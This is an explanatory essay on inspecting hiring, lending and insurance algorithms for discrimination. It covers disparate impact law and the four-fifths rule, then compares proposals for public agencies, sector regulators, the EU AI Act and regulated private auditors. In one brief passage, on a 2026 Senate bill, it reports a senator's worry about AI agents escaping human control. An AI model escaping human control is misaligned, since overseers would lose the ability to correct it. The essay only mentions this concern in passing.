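# Public Inspection and Independent Auditing of Algorithms for Discrimination

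## What it means to inspect an algorithm for discrimination

Employers, lenders, insurers, public agencies and online platforms use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan, insurance or benefits, and who sees an advertisement. An algorithmic decision system is software that scores, ranks or selects people for these purposes, or recommends a decision about them. Many countries forbid discrimination in such decisions against protected groups, meaning people who share a trait such as race or sex. These laws were hard to enforce long before computers were used, because people who discriminate may hide it or not know they are doing it.

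Some people propose that public bodies inspect algorithmic decision systems for discrimination, as other bodies test cars and inspect restaurant kitchens. Others would give the work to private auditors, and some oppose a special regime altogether. Any such scheme must specify what the examiner looks at and what counts as a fault.

### One hiring tool, from vendor to applicant

An employer hiring salespeople might receive more applications than its recruiters can read and buy a screening tool from a vendor, the company that builds and sells it. The employer is the deployer, because it uses the tool on people. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 vendors and found that eight built their tools from data on the client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as sales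 figures, performance reviews or how long people stay.

In our example, the employer chooses sales. Its current salespeople take the vendor's assessment, which may be a questionnaire, a game or a recorded video interview. The vendor matches each person's answers with their sales and runs a training program on this data to find the combination of answers that best predicts sales. The training produces a second program that scores new applicants on their answers. The employer sets a cut-off, and applicants who score above it go on to a recruiter.

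*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) calls the training program the "trainer" and the scoring program the "screener". It argues that if the vendor follows the standard procedure, any discrimination in the scores comes from people's earlier choices about the outcome, the inputs and the training, not from the screener itself. If this is right, an examiner who inspects only the screener will miss the source of any discrimination.

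Past data are the best-known source of discrimination in algorithms. In 2018 the journalist Jeffrey Dastin reported that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had come to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recounts. A subtler problem is that an employer has performance data only for the people it hired. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very capable women and so, among female applicants, hires only those who interviewed badly. A tool that learns from those hires will underrate women in general, even though the data are accurate.

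The choice of outcome to predict can also make an algorithm discriminate. A data-entry firm could measure output by the amount of data entered or by hours at work, and women who do more of the childcare may score worse on hours than on data entered. Managers' ratings are riskier, because a tool trained to predict human judgements will reproduce any bias in them.

Deleting the "sex" and "race" fields does not stop an algorithm from discriminating, because other inputs can stand in for them. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) lists postal code, university and use of language as examples. Video contains more of this information, since a face can reveal ethnicity, sex and age, and perhaps something about health. Too little information can also cause harm. Kleinberg and colleagues give the case of an employer that records which high school applicants attended but not how well they did there. A tool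 that has only the school's name will miss the strong students from weak schools, many of whom belong to minorities because schools in the United States remain heavily segregated by race.

The share of each group that passes also depends on the cut-off score, which the employer may set long after the vendor has finished the model. Suppose that 90 of 100 men and 86 of 100 women score above 50, while 20 of the men and 10 of the women score above 80. With a cut-off of 50, the tool passes nearly equal shares of men and women, but with a cut-off of 80, the same model passes men at twice the rate of women.

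The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, advised employers in *Select Issues* (2023) that they may be liable for a discriminatory tool even if an outside vendor developed it. The court in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a large seller of personnel software, has yet to decide whether the vendor is liable as well. The law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court found it plausible to treat Workday as its customers' "agent" because they had delegated the rejecting and advancing of candidates to it. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of job seekers aged 40 and over across the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). That ruling required only a low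 standard of proof and did not decide whether Workday's software discriminates.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A gap between groups is not always discrimination under the law. If one group has had worse schooling, an accurate tool may well score its members lower on average. US law uses two concepts to distinguish the cases.

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. A tool that took points off every woman's score would be a clear example. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) notes that the European Union's counterpart is direct discrimination.

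A rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The idea entered US employment law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without intent to discriminate.

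Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on job discrimination, in 1991. A case now goes through up to three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice, here the screening tool, causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the tool by showing that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity", for instance with evidence that scores predict sales. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. This last step may matter more for software than it did for paper tests. Raghavan and colleagues observe that a vendor can often search many versions of a model at trivial cost, so an employer will find it harder to claim it had no better option.

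The two prohibitions can conflict. An employer that raises women's scores to close a gap is basing decisions on sex, which is disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the department because it had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Changing a tool during development is safer, at least under the EEOC's 2023 reading of the law, which allows an employer that finds an adverse impact at that stage to adjust the tool or choose another.

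The federal government has since turned against much of the doctrine. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion written for the EEOC, concludes that the agency's guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so liability "without regard to an employer's likely intent" pushes employers to decide by race to avoid lawsuits. Under its reading, disparate impact should count only as a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still lose disparate impact cases, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).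 But any federal inspectors would have to work under an executive branch that reads the law this way.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Lawyers and auditors usually begin the search for disparate impact with a simple sum. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the system selects:

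- men: 50 / 100 = 0.5
- women: 40 / 100 = 0.4

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an algorithm selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for women and 1 for men. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, uses these figures to explain the bias audits that New York City requires for some hiring tools.

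Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact. The women's ratio is exactly 0.8, so the tool just meets the rule. If it had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which remain in the regulations of the EEOC (2024). It is a rule of thumb for deciding where to look more closely, not the legal test. A tool with a ratio of 0.6 may be lawful if the employer can justify it, and one with a ratio of 0.9 may be unlawful. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact (their term for disparate impact) if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers.

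The same ratio is stronger evidence of unequal chances when more people are screened. If men and women had equal chances, luck alone would produce a gap as wide as 50 of 100 men against 40 of 100 women in roughly one comparison out of six. A popular screening tool handles larger numbers. If 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women advance, the ratio is still 0.8 and the tool still meets the rule, but luck would produce a gap that wide less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

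The guidelines do not bind the public as a statute does, because the EEOC can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The National Law Review reported that the agency planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines without changing other agencies' use of them. Final action was projected for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule had appeared by early December 2026. Rescission would remove the EEOC's endorsement of the four-fifths rule, though anyone with the figures could still do the calculation.

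### What an examiner can see

How much an examination can establish depends on access, which comes in four main kinds:

- With outputs only, the examiner feeds in invented applications and compares the scores that come back.
- Records of real decisions show who applied and whom the tool advanced, which is what the examiner needs to work out selection rates.
- With the model and its data, the examiner can run the tool on any applicant, change one detail at a time, and repeat the training.
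- Staff and documents can reveal why the employer chose this outcome and that cut-off, and what recruiters do with the scores.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) examined only the outputs of 14 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. It tested them with paired résumés whose names suggested different races or sexes, using 24,024 paired postings per model. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer generations of models. This kind of test isolates the effect of a name, and it needs nobody's permission if the model is open to the public. It cannot show how a particular employer's real applicants fared, because they differ in far more than their names.

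An examiner has to run the model, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, nobody can work out what such a program will do by reading its code. They propose that the law should require companies to keep all the components, including the training data, so that an outsider can repeat the training and see whether the company's version is suspiciously worse at predicting the stated outcome. Without such a requirement, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

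### Four activities that share a name

*Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, uses the word "audit" for examinations by a company's own staff, by outside firms and by regulators. These differ in who can see what and who can force a change, and approval before sale differs from all three.

In a company's own impact assessment, the vendor or the deployer examines the algorithm, with access to all its own files and staff. It can do this before launch and at intervals afterwards. Either company may still lack information it needs, because the vendor holds the model and the employer holds the records of whom it hired. Some vendors have done serious assessments. HireVue and pymetrics, two of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues studied, described testing a model for adverse impact, removing or reducing the influence of inputs closely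 tied to the protected trait, and testing again before use. Of the 18, 15 mentioned bias on their websites, but only seven discussed compliance or adverse impact in their own products. If the company finds a problem, its management decides whether to act.

In a private audit, an independent auditor who had no part in building, selling or using the system tests it against stated criteria. The company being examined often pays. It either commissions the audit itself or is required to have one by law, and the auditor usually sees only what the company agrees to show. The auditor can report faults but cannot order the company to fix them. A statute can give audits some force. New York City, for example, bars employers from using a covered tool that has not been audited in the past year, though the law sets no minimum ratio that the tool must reach. Academics and journalists also audit systems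 uninvited, generally by examining only the outputs. The DRCF found that in most fields auditors could enter the market without any check on their quality, and held that an audit without agreed standards can give advice but not assurance.

Public inspection is an examination by a public body with the legal power to demand access and order changes. Inspections may be routine or follow a complaint, and normally take place once the system is in use. Inspectors can in principle require all four kinds of access, but the extent of each regulator's powers depends on its statute. The DRCF cites a case from outside discrimination law in which Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions.

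Approval before sale requires an authority to examine and pass a product before any customer may buy it. The vendor has to supply whatever evidence the authority demands. The authority can keep the product off the market, which is a stronger power than ordering repairs later. Examining a hiring tool this early is difficult because a new product has no record of real decisions to examine. There may also be no single product to approve. Of the 18 vendors that Raghavan and colleagues studied, 15 offered assessments that they built or adapted for each client, so two employers could buy the same brand and get different models. An authority could approve the vendor's method, or it could examine each version separately, which would require many more examinations.

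## The case for public inspectors, in a new agency or in existing regulators

Supporters of public inspection argue that people cannot check the systems used to assess them, that companies have little reason to check on their behalf, and that only a public body can force a company to give access to its records. For example, an applicant rejected by a screening tool usually gets a short email and may not know that software scored the application. She cannot see her score, the cut-off or how other applicants did, so she cannot tell whether the rejection was discriminatory.

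Even experts may struggle to find the cause of a biased result. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, imagines a company that picks promising job candidates using machine learning, software that works out its own rules from examples. If the tool disfavours one race, the cause might be biased data, a programmer's typing error or chance. Blame is also hard to assign, because one company may write the code, another may sell the training data, and a third may have a person confirm each recommendation.

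A vendor's customers are employers, not the applicants its tool rejects. A company that tests its own tool and finds a gap must either pay for a fix or keep a record that a plaintiff's lawyer may later obtain. Voluntary checks therefore tend to attract companies with little to hide. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs an auditing firm, has admitted this against her own commercial interest. *The algorithm police is coming. Will it have teeth?* (Kayser-Bril, 2020), an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reports that she wrote that her clients mostly had good algorithms and that companies with bad ones "would never hire me to audit them."

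A court can also order a company to hand over records, so it is a slight overstatement to say that only a public body can compel access. But the applicant must first bring a plausible claim, often without the evidence to support it, and lawsuits are slow. The plaintiff in the Workday case sued in 2023 and is still waiting for a decision. An inspector could start from the records, and could visit companies that nobody has complained about.

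### A new agency

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer who worked at the US Justice Department when he wrote his article, wants a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. The agency would first sort algorithms into types. His sample scale has five:

- Type 0, "White Box": a fixed set of instructions.
- Type 1, "Grey Box": the results can vary, but people can easily predict and explain how.
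- Type 2, "Black Box": people find the behaviour difficult or impossible to predict or explain.
- Type 3, "Sentient": the algorithm can pass for a human in conversation.
- Type 4, "Singularity": the algorithm can repeatedly improve itself.

Only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types would face scrutiny, so most algorithms would be exempt. Complexity is a poor guide to discrimination, though this approach may be sensible for accidents. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* had a disparate impact, and it was about as simple as a hiring rule can be. A formula that awards points for a diploma and an unbroken work history would be Type 0 on this scale and could have the same effect.

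The agency would also set performance standards for particular uses. Tutt suggests that a self-driving car should have to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that it is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he takes from US road statistics for 2012. A job-screening algorithm would have to show, with the same confidence, that the applicants it favours do not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. He bases this standard on the four-fifths rule, so he presumably means that the impact ratio must be at least 0.8.

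Requiring 95% confidence makes this much stricter than the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, which meets the four-fifths rule. But with so few people, the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 0.70, so the tool would fail Tutt's standard. If it advanced 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, the lower limit on the ratio would be about 0.83 and the tool would pass. At these selection rates, a vendor would need trial results for roughly 430 men and 430 women to pass. The vendor might have trouble finding that many people from a small minority group.

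Some algorithms would need the agency's approval before anyone could use them. The agency would work with the company to design studies that show whether the product meets the standard. It could also approve a product for limited use, as with a driving system that is safe only on highways, and punish anyone who marketed it for other uses. Similarly, it might approve a hiring tool for one occupation and a certain range of cut-offs.

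Tutt also describes lighter powers. The agency could have outside organisations certify a company's code or training data without publishing them, or require a plain statement of how well the algorithm works and what errors it is likely to make. A heavier power would let the agency override trade secrecy and order the company to disclose technical details.

Tutt uses the history of the FDA to answer critics who say that such an agency is premature or would stifle innovation. The FDA met the same objections. In 1937 a drug company mixed an antibacterial medicine with a sweet-tasting but poisonous liquid and sold the product without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and in 1938 Congress authorised the FDA to review drugs before sale.

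This history fits discrimination less well than it fits self-driving cars. The deaths were visible, and investigators could trace them to a bottle. When a hiring tool wrongly turns women away, each one receives an ordinary rejection, and nobody may ever add the rejections up. That is a reason to check tools before use, but it also means the kind of scandal that gave the FDA its powers may never come.

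The FDA's experience suggests that an agency could approve software without reverse-engineering it. When the FDA cleared the Apple Watch in 2018 to detect irregular heart rhythms, many people worried that the agency would get stuck trying to do that, according to *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*. Instead, Apple supplied large clinical studies and results for different demographic groups, and the FDA could judge the company's data and methods. A hiring tool is harder to validate this way because, while a cardiologist can check whether a heartbeat was irregular, nobody can observe how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

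Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposes a different model, based on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane, train and boat accidents and reports on their causes. His *Do we need a national algorithms safety board* points out that an algorithm that kills nobody can still lead to a person losing a job or a loan, or being falsely accused of a crime. His proposed board would review how algorithms work, investigate failures and tell the public about them, according to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, which appeared after he lectured on the idea in 2017. His 2017 slides, *Algorithmic Accountability*, list the powers to subpoena evidence and enforce recommendations among the features of retrospective oversight. The transport board can subpoena evidence but cannot enforce its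 recommendations.

An investigation board would not delay new products, and its published reports would let every vendor learn from one vendor's mistake. But a board can only investigate failures it knows about, and discrimination is harder to notice than a plane crash. Employers would probably have to report their selection rates, or somebody would have to test tools routinely.

Three other proposals differ mainly in what would trigger an inspection. In January 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, of the Alan Turing Institute in London and the University of Oxford, called for a watchdog that would examine a system on behalf of people who thought its automated decisions unfair. They had studied the European Union's new data protection law and concluded that it gave people no right to an explanation of a particular decision. But the watchdog would depend on complaints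 from people who suspect that software has wronged them.

In 2020 the computer scientists Erik Learned-Miller and Joy Buolamwini and two colleagues called for a federal office for face recognition. They too borrowed from the FDA, but would sort products by the risk of the intended use. The same software can unlock a phone or identify a suspect, and a mistake about a suspect matters far more. Sorting by risk is better suited to addressing discrimination than Tutt's scale, since it would cover a crude formula that decides who gets a job.

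In 2018 the British mathematician Hannah Fry made the case for a public regulator of algorithms to a wider audience. She compared the sale of algorithms to the days when anyone could bottle a coloured liquid and call it medicine, and she wanted a body like the FDA that would protect companies' intellectual property while making sure that an algorithm's benefits to society outweighed its harms. The test in discrimination law is narrower, so a tool that finds better staff for thousands of employers might pass Fry's test and still unlawfully exclude older applicants.

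Calls for an "FDA for AI" multiplied in 2023, after ChatGPT was released. Carpenter (2024) cites the researcher Gary Marcus, who wanted an FDA-like body to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployments, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which wanted general-purpose models to be "safe before sale". By then the debate had largely moved from systems used to judge people to the large models behind chatbots.

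### Inspectors in existing regulators

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued instead for using existing regulators in its 2018 annual report. Its first recommendation was that governments give sector regulators, which each oversee one field such as banking or medicine, more power to oversee, audit and monitor AI in that field. It warned that a general AI safety body would struggle to acquire the expertise each field demands. Kayser-Bril reports that some European regulators similarly told AlgorithmWatch they wanted their own data scientists instead of a shared pool, because much of the expertise needed to audit an algorithm is specific to its context.

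Tutt disagrees. One algorithm might someday both drive a car and fly an aircraft, and two regulators could then treat it differently. Neither would readily learn from the other's mistakes. He also doubts that ten agencies could each hire enough of the few people who understand such systems.

Tutt's other argument comes from consumer finance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US bank regulators had the power to protect borrowers but cared more about the banks' profits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection agency, wanted to protect them but lacked the power. Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren argued for a single agency with both the power and the motivation, and Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Tutt expects existing regulators to neglect algorithms in the same way, and in 2017 he considered the bureau the best model for a new agency.

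In February 2025 the bureau's acting director told its staff to stop nearly all work. A government that dislikes a single agency's mission can halt that agency's work with one order. Separate regulators are only partly safer, because the same administration has also turned the EEOC and federal bank regulators against disparate impact, though it does not control state regulators.

Regulators can also be captured, coming to serve the industry they oversee. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that FDA-style oversight could create openings for capture, turn into "check-box certification" and distract from the enforcement powers that governments already have. Tutt accepts that concentrating authority increases the risk of capture, but expects dispersed authority to lead to incoherence and inaction. He also notes that two agencies with shared responsibility are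 harder to capture than one, and that a new agency would add expertise even if the others kept primary responsibility for their fields. This is hard to reconcile with his demand that it have "ultimate authority" over algorithmic safety. His arguments about talent and shared lessons support a central body of experts, but they do not show that it should have final authority over what counts as discrimination in lending.

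Sector regulators also leave gaps, even where they have the right expertise. The NarxCare program scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* explains that because the program does not explicitly recommend a treatment, it falls outside the FDA's current definition of medical software and needs no review before sale. The paper refers to a growing number of reports that patients, particularly in marginalised communities, could not get pain treatment because of their scores.

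In early 2020, France was planning a compromise in which a government task force of data scientists would support the existing regulators, according to an official who spoke to Kayser-Bril. The competition authority, for example, could demand data from online shops and ask the task force to check it for signs of price-fixing. The authority would keep its legal powers and market knowledge, and the task force would provide the technical skills.

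### How the comparisons with cars and kitchens work

Supporters of a new agency and supporters of existing regulators both cite vehicle regulation. Tutt uses road deaths to show that an agency can define "safe enough" as a number. The AI Now Institute's 2018 report named the US road safety and aviation regulators as examples of bodies that know one field well, which supports relying on specialist regulators rather than a single new agency. Shneiderman borrows the practice of investigating accidents. All three assume that vehicle regulation works, which would have to be checked against the evidence on road deaths, defects and recalls.

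Kayser-Bril argues that the experts who examine online platforms would be trustworthy only if they could see the platforms' real data and the algorithms running on the servers that customers use. They would need physical access to the data centres, "much like hygiene inspectors come unannounced in a restaurant's kitchen." Surprise matters because a company with a month's warning could prepare a version of its software that would pass the inspection.

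Visiting a data centre would reveal very little, because an inspector cannot see discrimination by looking at the machines. The building may also belong to someone other than the organisation being inspected. Kayser-Bril mentions that France's national store of health data relies on Microsoft's servers and that Germany's federal police rely on Amazon's. A surprise inspection would be more useful if inspectors had the power to log in without notice, copy the version of the algorithm in use and take the records of recent decisions before anyone could change them.

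The two comparisons also imply inspecting different companies. A car regulator deals with the manufacturer and its design, and leaves the driving to others, while a hygiene inspector deals with the restaurant rather than the companies that made its equipment. With a hiring tool, either the vendor's model or the employer's cut-off can cause the discrimination, so a regime that copied only one of these approaches would inspect one company and miss discrimination caused by the other.

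### One score, three buyers

A product used in several industries is a good test of the two designs. Suppose a US data company sells a "reliability score" from 0 to 100, based on people's bill payments and how often they have changed jobs and addresses. A bank uses the score to approve loans, a car insurer to set premiums and an employer to shortlist applicants. Members of one ethnic minority rent and move more often, so they get lower scores on average.

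The bank would probably see an inspector first, because federal examiners visit banks routinely and can demand their records. They would know how to check whether the score predicts missed payments. But if the bank set a low cut-off that nearly equal shares of the majority and the minority passed, the examiners would see little wrong, and they might be right about the bank. They may not even look, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners in July 2025 to stop examining for disparate impact.

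The insurer answers to the insurance department of each state where it sells policies. These departments would ask whether the score predicts claims, because insurance law generally allows price differences that match differences in expected losses. Many states let car insurers charge men and women different prices, though lenders and employers may not treat the sexes differently in this way. An insurance inspector could therefore find that the minority pays more and that the law permits it.

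The employer might never see an inspector, because the EEOC investigates when a worker, an applicant or one of its own commissioners files a charge, rather than making routine visits. Workers and applicants who have never heard of the score are unlikely to file one. If investigators did come, they might find that the majority passes the employer's high cut-off at twice the rate of the minority. They would then ask whether the score has anything to do with the job, and the employer may be unable to answer because the vendor has the model and the data behind it.

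None of these inspectors would be responsible for the vendor's product as a whole. Each could examine its own buyer carefully and never learn that changes of address lower the minority's scores in all three places. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs reports on people for all three uses (credit, insurance and employment), but it deals mainly with accuracy, privacy and notice to the person concerned, and does not forbid discrimination.

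A single agency could go to the vendor, run the model at every cut-off, find the problem with addresses and alert all three buyers. But it would not know how many more loans would go bad if the vendor dropped addresses from the score, or whether a given state permits the resulting difference in premiums. Nor would it know whether it is sensible to expect a seasonal warehouse worker to stay in one job for a long time. It would have to learn three industries and their laws, or ask the regulators that already know them.

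This favours dividing the work much as France planned. A central team would examine vendors' models, and sector regulators would judge each use. The team would need its own power to demand access from vendors, since a bank regulator's powers may not reach a company that also sells to employers. The main risk is that each body waits for the other to act. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the central team to send its findings to every regulator that oversees companies using the product, and requiring those regulators to respond.

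### What lawmakers have proposed and enacted

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, the main US proposal on discrimination by algorithms, would give public inspectors only a small role. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke first introduced it in 2019 and have since introduced revised versions, but Congress has not passed any of them. The 2022 version would have required large companies to assess the effects of automated systems they use in critical decisions, such as those on jobs, credit, housing and health care, and to send summaries to the FTC. It would also have given the FTC a new technology bureau and created a public database with some of the information.

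Under this bill, companies would have examined themselves and written summaries for the FTC to read. The FTC could have investigated a company that broke the rules, but the bill would not have required it to conduct regular inspections. The bill would also have applied only to companies within the FTC's jurisdiction, which excludes banks. The employer that bought the reliability score might therefore have had to assess it, but the bank would not. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists another bill aimed at discrimination, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Congress has not passed either.

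The bill that attracted more attention in 2026 has a different purpose. It would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the government before releasing them. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, joined by Andy Kim, tried to force a vote on it. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that Schatz was worried about catastrophe and about AI agents that escape human control, and its account of the bill does not mention discrimination. An earlier Warner bill, dated July (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines the models it covers by serious risks to "national security, national economic security, or public health or safety". A tool that marks down older applicants poses none of these risks. The large language model underneath it might qualify, but because of its other capabilities.

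Another bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. According to MeriTalk, the agency would monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and enforce a ban on superintelligence. Tutt's design, a new agency that reviews algorithms before release, has thus appeared in congressional bills, but those bills are about catastrophic risks.

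The European Union has gone furthest in giving public bodies legal powers over these systems. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, lists certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, and pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. The Act classifies systems by use, as Learned-Miller and Buolamwini proposed, so even a simple model can count as high-risk. Car insurance, one of the three uses of the reliability score, is not on the list.

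For most of these uses, the Act relies on self-certification. The vendor checks its own product against the rules, which include examining the training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and declares that it complies. No authority has to approve the product first, but national authorities can check it afterwards. They can demand documents and training data, and can obtain the source code if other checks prove insufficient. Under the EU's general law on product inspections, they can also inspect unannounced, and the AI Act lets them do so remotely. This comes close to AlgorithmWatch's kitchen inspector. If a product breaks the rules, the authorities can order the company to fix it or take it off the market.

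The Act has each country choose its own authorities rather than naming a single agency, and existing financial supervisors normally oversee the systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services. The Act also gives a role to equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination. As passed, it lets them demand the documents that companies must keep under the Act. If the documents are not enough to show whether a system discriminates, the equality body can ask the market authority to organise a technical test. Experts in discrimination law can therefore start an examination that people with technical skills carry out, but only the market authority can order changes under the Act.

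An equality body's right to see a vendor's documents on a hiring tool or credit score is of little use until the vendor has a duty to write them. The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on these systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

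## The case for independent auditors working under public rules

Governments employ few people who can examine an algorithmic decision system, which limits how much public inspection they can do. The 2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have given the FTC 75 new posts (Raji, Xu and colleagues, *Outsider Oversight*, 2022). If those 75 people worked in teams of three and each examination took a month, they would examine 300 systems a year. A single organisation may rely on dozens or hundreds of algorithms (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, 2024). Some people would therefore have private specialists examine the systems, while the state writes the rules and checks the auditors' work.

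Private audit firms can grow with demand because the companies they audit pay for the work. They can also offer higher salaries than most public bodies and hire experts in a new kind of system without waiting for a legislature to approve the budget. Raji and colleagues are sceptical of audits that companies control, but even they think a fully public inspection system is unlikely soon, because the work requires far more people and expertise than government agencies have.

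Outsiders may also ask questions that an official tester has overlooked. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It measured them only after outside researchers published an audit of commercial face-analysis products. In 2019 it reported that some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

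The main precedent is financial auditing. A company listed on a stock exchange prepares its accounts, and a private accounting firm checks them against published standards and signs an opinion that investors can rely on. US law has required this since the 1930s. No government office could check the books of every listed company each year.

Financial auditing is a precedent for private auditors under public supervision, though the supervision came almost seventy years after audits became mandatory. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client probably contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies.

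### Auditing without public rules

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues studied the market for algorithm audits when it had almost no rules. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations involved in auditing, interviewed ten leading figures and sent out a survey. Of the 152 people who answered, 56 had taken part in an audit.

Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several said confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing more. About 80% had recommended changes that the company never made, and 28 of 43 said companies would not commit to fixing problems within a set time. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing firm called Parity, said companies' lawyers often thought a company had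 some legal protection if it did not know how much its models discriminated.

The numbers are small and mostly from the United States, and auditors who want stronger powers have a reason to stress how little clients listen. But the researchers could see for themselves how few auditors published anything.

Supporters of regulated auditing want rules to deal with these weaknesses. A complete system would have six parts:

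- **Written criteria** make it less likely that two auditors will reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.
- **Accreditation** keeps out firms without the necessary skills, and a firm that cheats can lose it.
- **A rule on who chooses and pays the auditor** stops vendors from shopping for a lenient one.
- **Guaranteed access** stops a company from showing the auditor only its best product.
- **Publication** stops a company from burying a bad report or misquoting it.
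- **A regulator that audits the auditors** catches careless work that a satisfied client would never report.

### Turning a vague duty into criteria

New York City's law on hiring tools requires "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that includes at least a test for disparate impact. Two auditors could do very different things and both claim to have met this requirement. Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system complies with a law or standard by checking it against a published list of criteria. Each criterion must be specific enough for the auditor to judge from evidence whether the company has met it, and the system complies only if the company meets every criterion.

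They wrote 14 criteria for the New York law. Eight cover the disparate impact analysis and require the company, among other things, to define the tool, describe the data, say what counts as a favourable outcome and disclose the impact ratio of every disfavoured group. Three require the company to make someone accountable for the risk of disparate impact, define that person's duties and prove that they are carried out. The last three require an assessment of the tool's risks, including bias.

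The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor checks that they are genuine, for instance by watching an employee repeat a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report on which criteria the company met, and the system receives a certificate showing whether it passed.

The criterion on favourable outcomes shows why this precision matters. Suppose a tool ranks 100 men and 100 women and shows recruiters all 200, one page at a time. The first page contains 30 of the men and 15 of the women, and recruiters rarely look past it. The impact ratio is 1 if "selected" means appearing anywhere in the list, but 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5 if it means appearing on the first page. The company must justify its choice of outcome, and an auditor who knows how recruiters use the tool can reject a bad choice.

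Like the law itself, the 14 criteria set no minimum impact ratio. A tool with a ratio of 0.5 could therefore pass if the company had calculated and disclosed the figure properly, and many applicants would misunderstand what its certificate meant.

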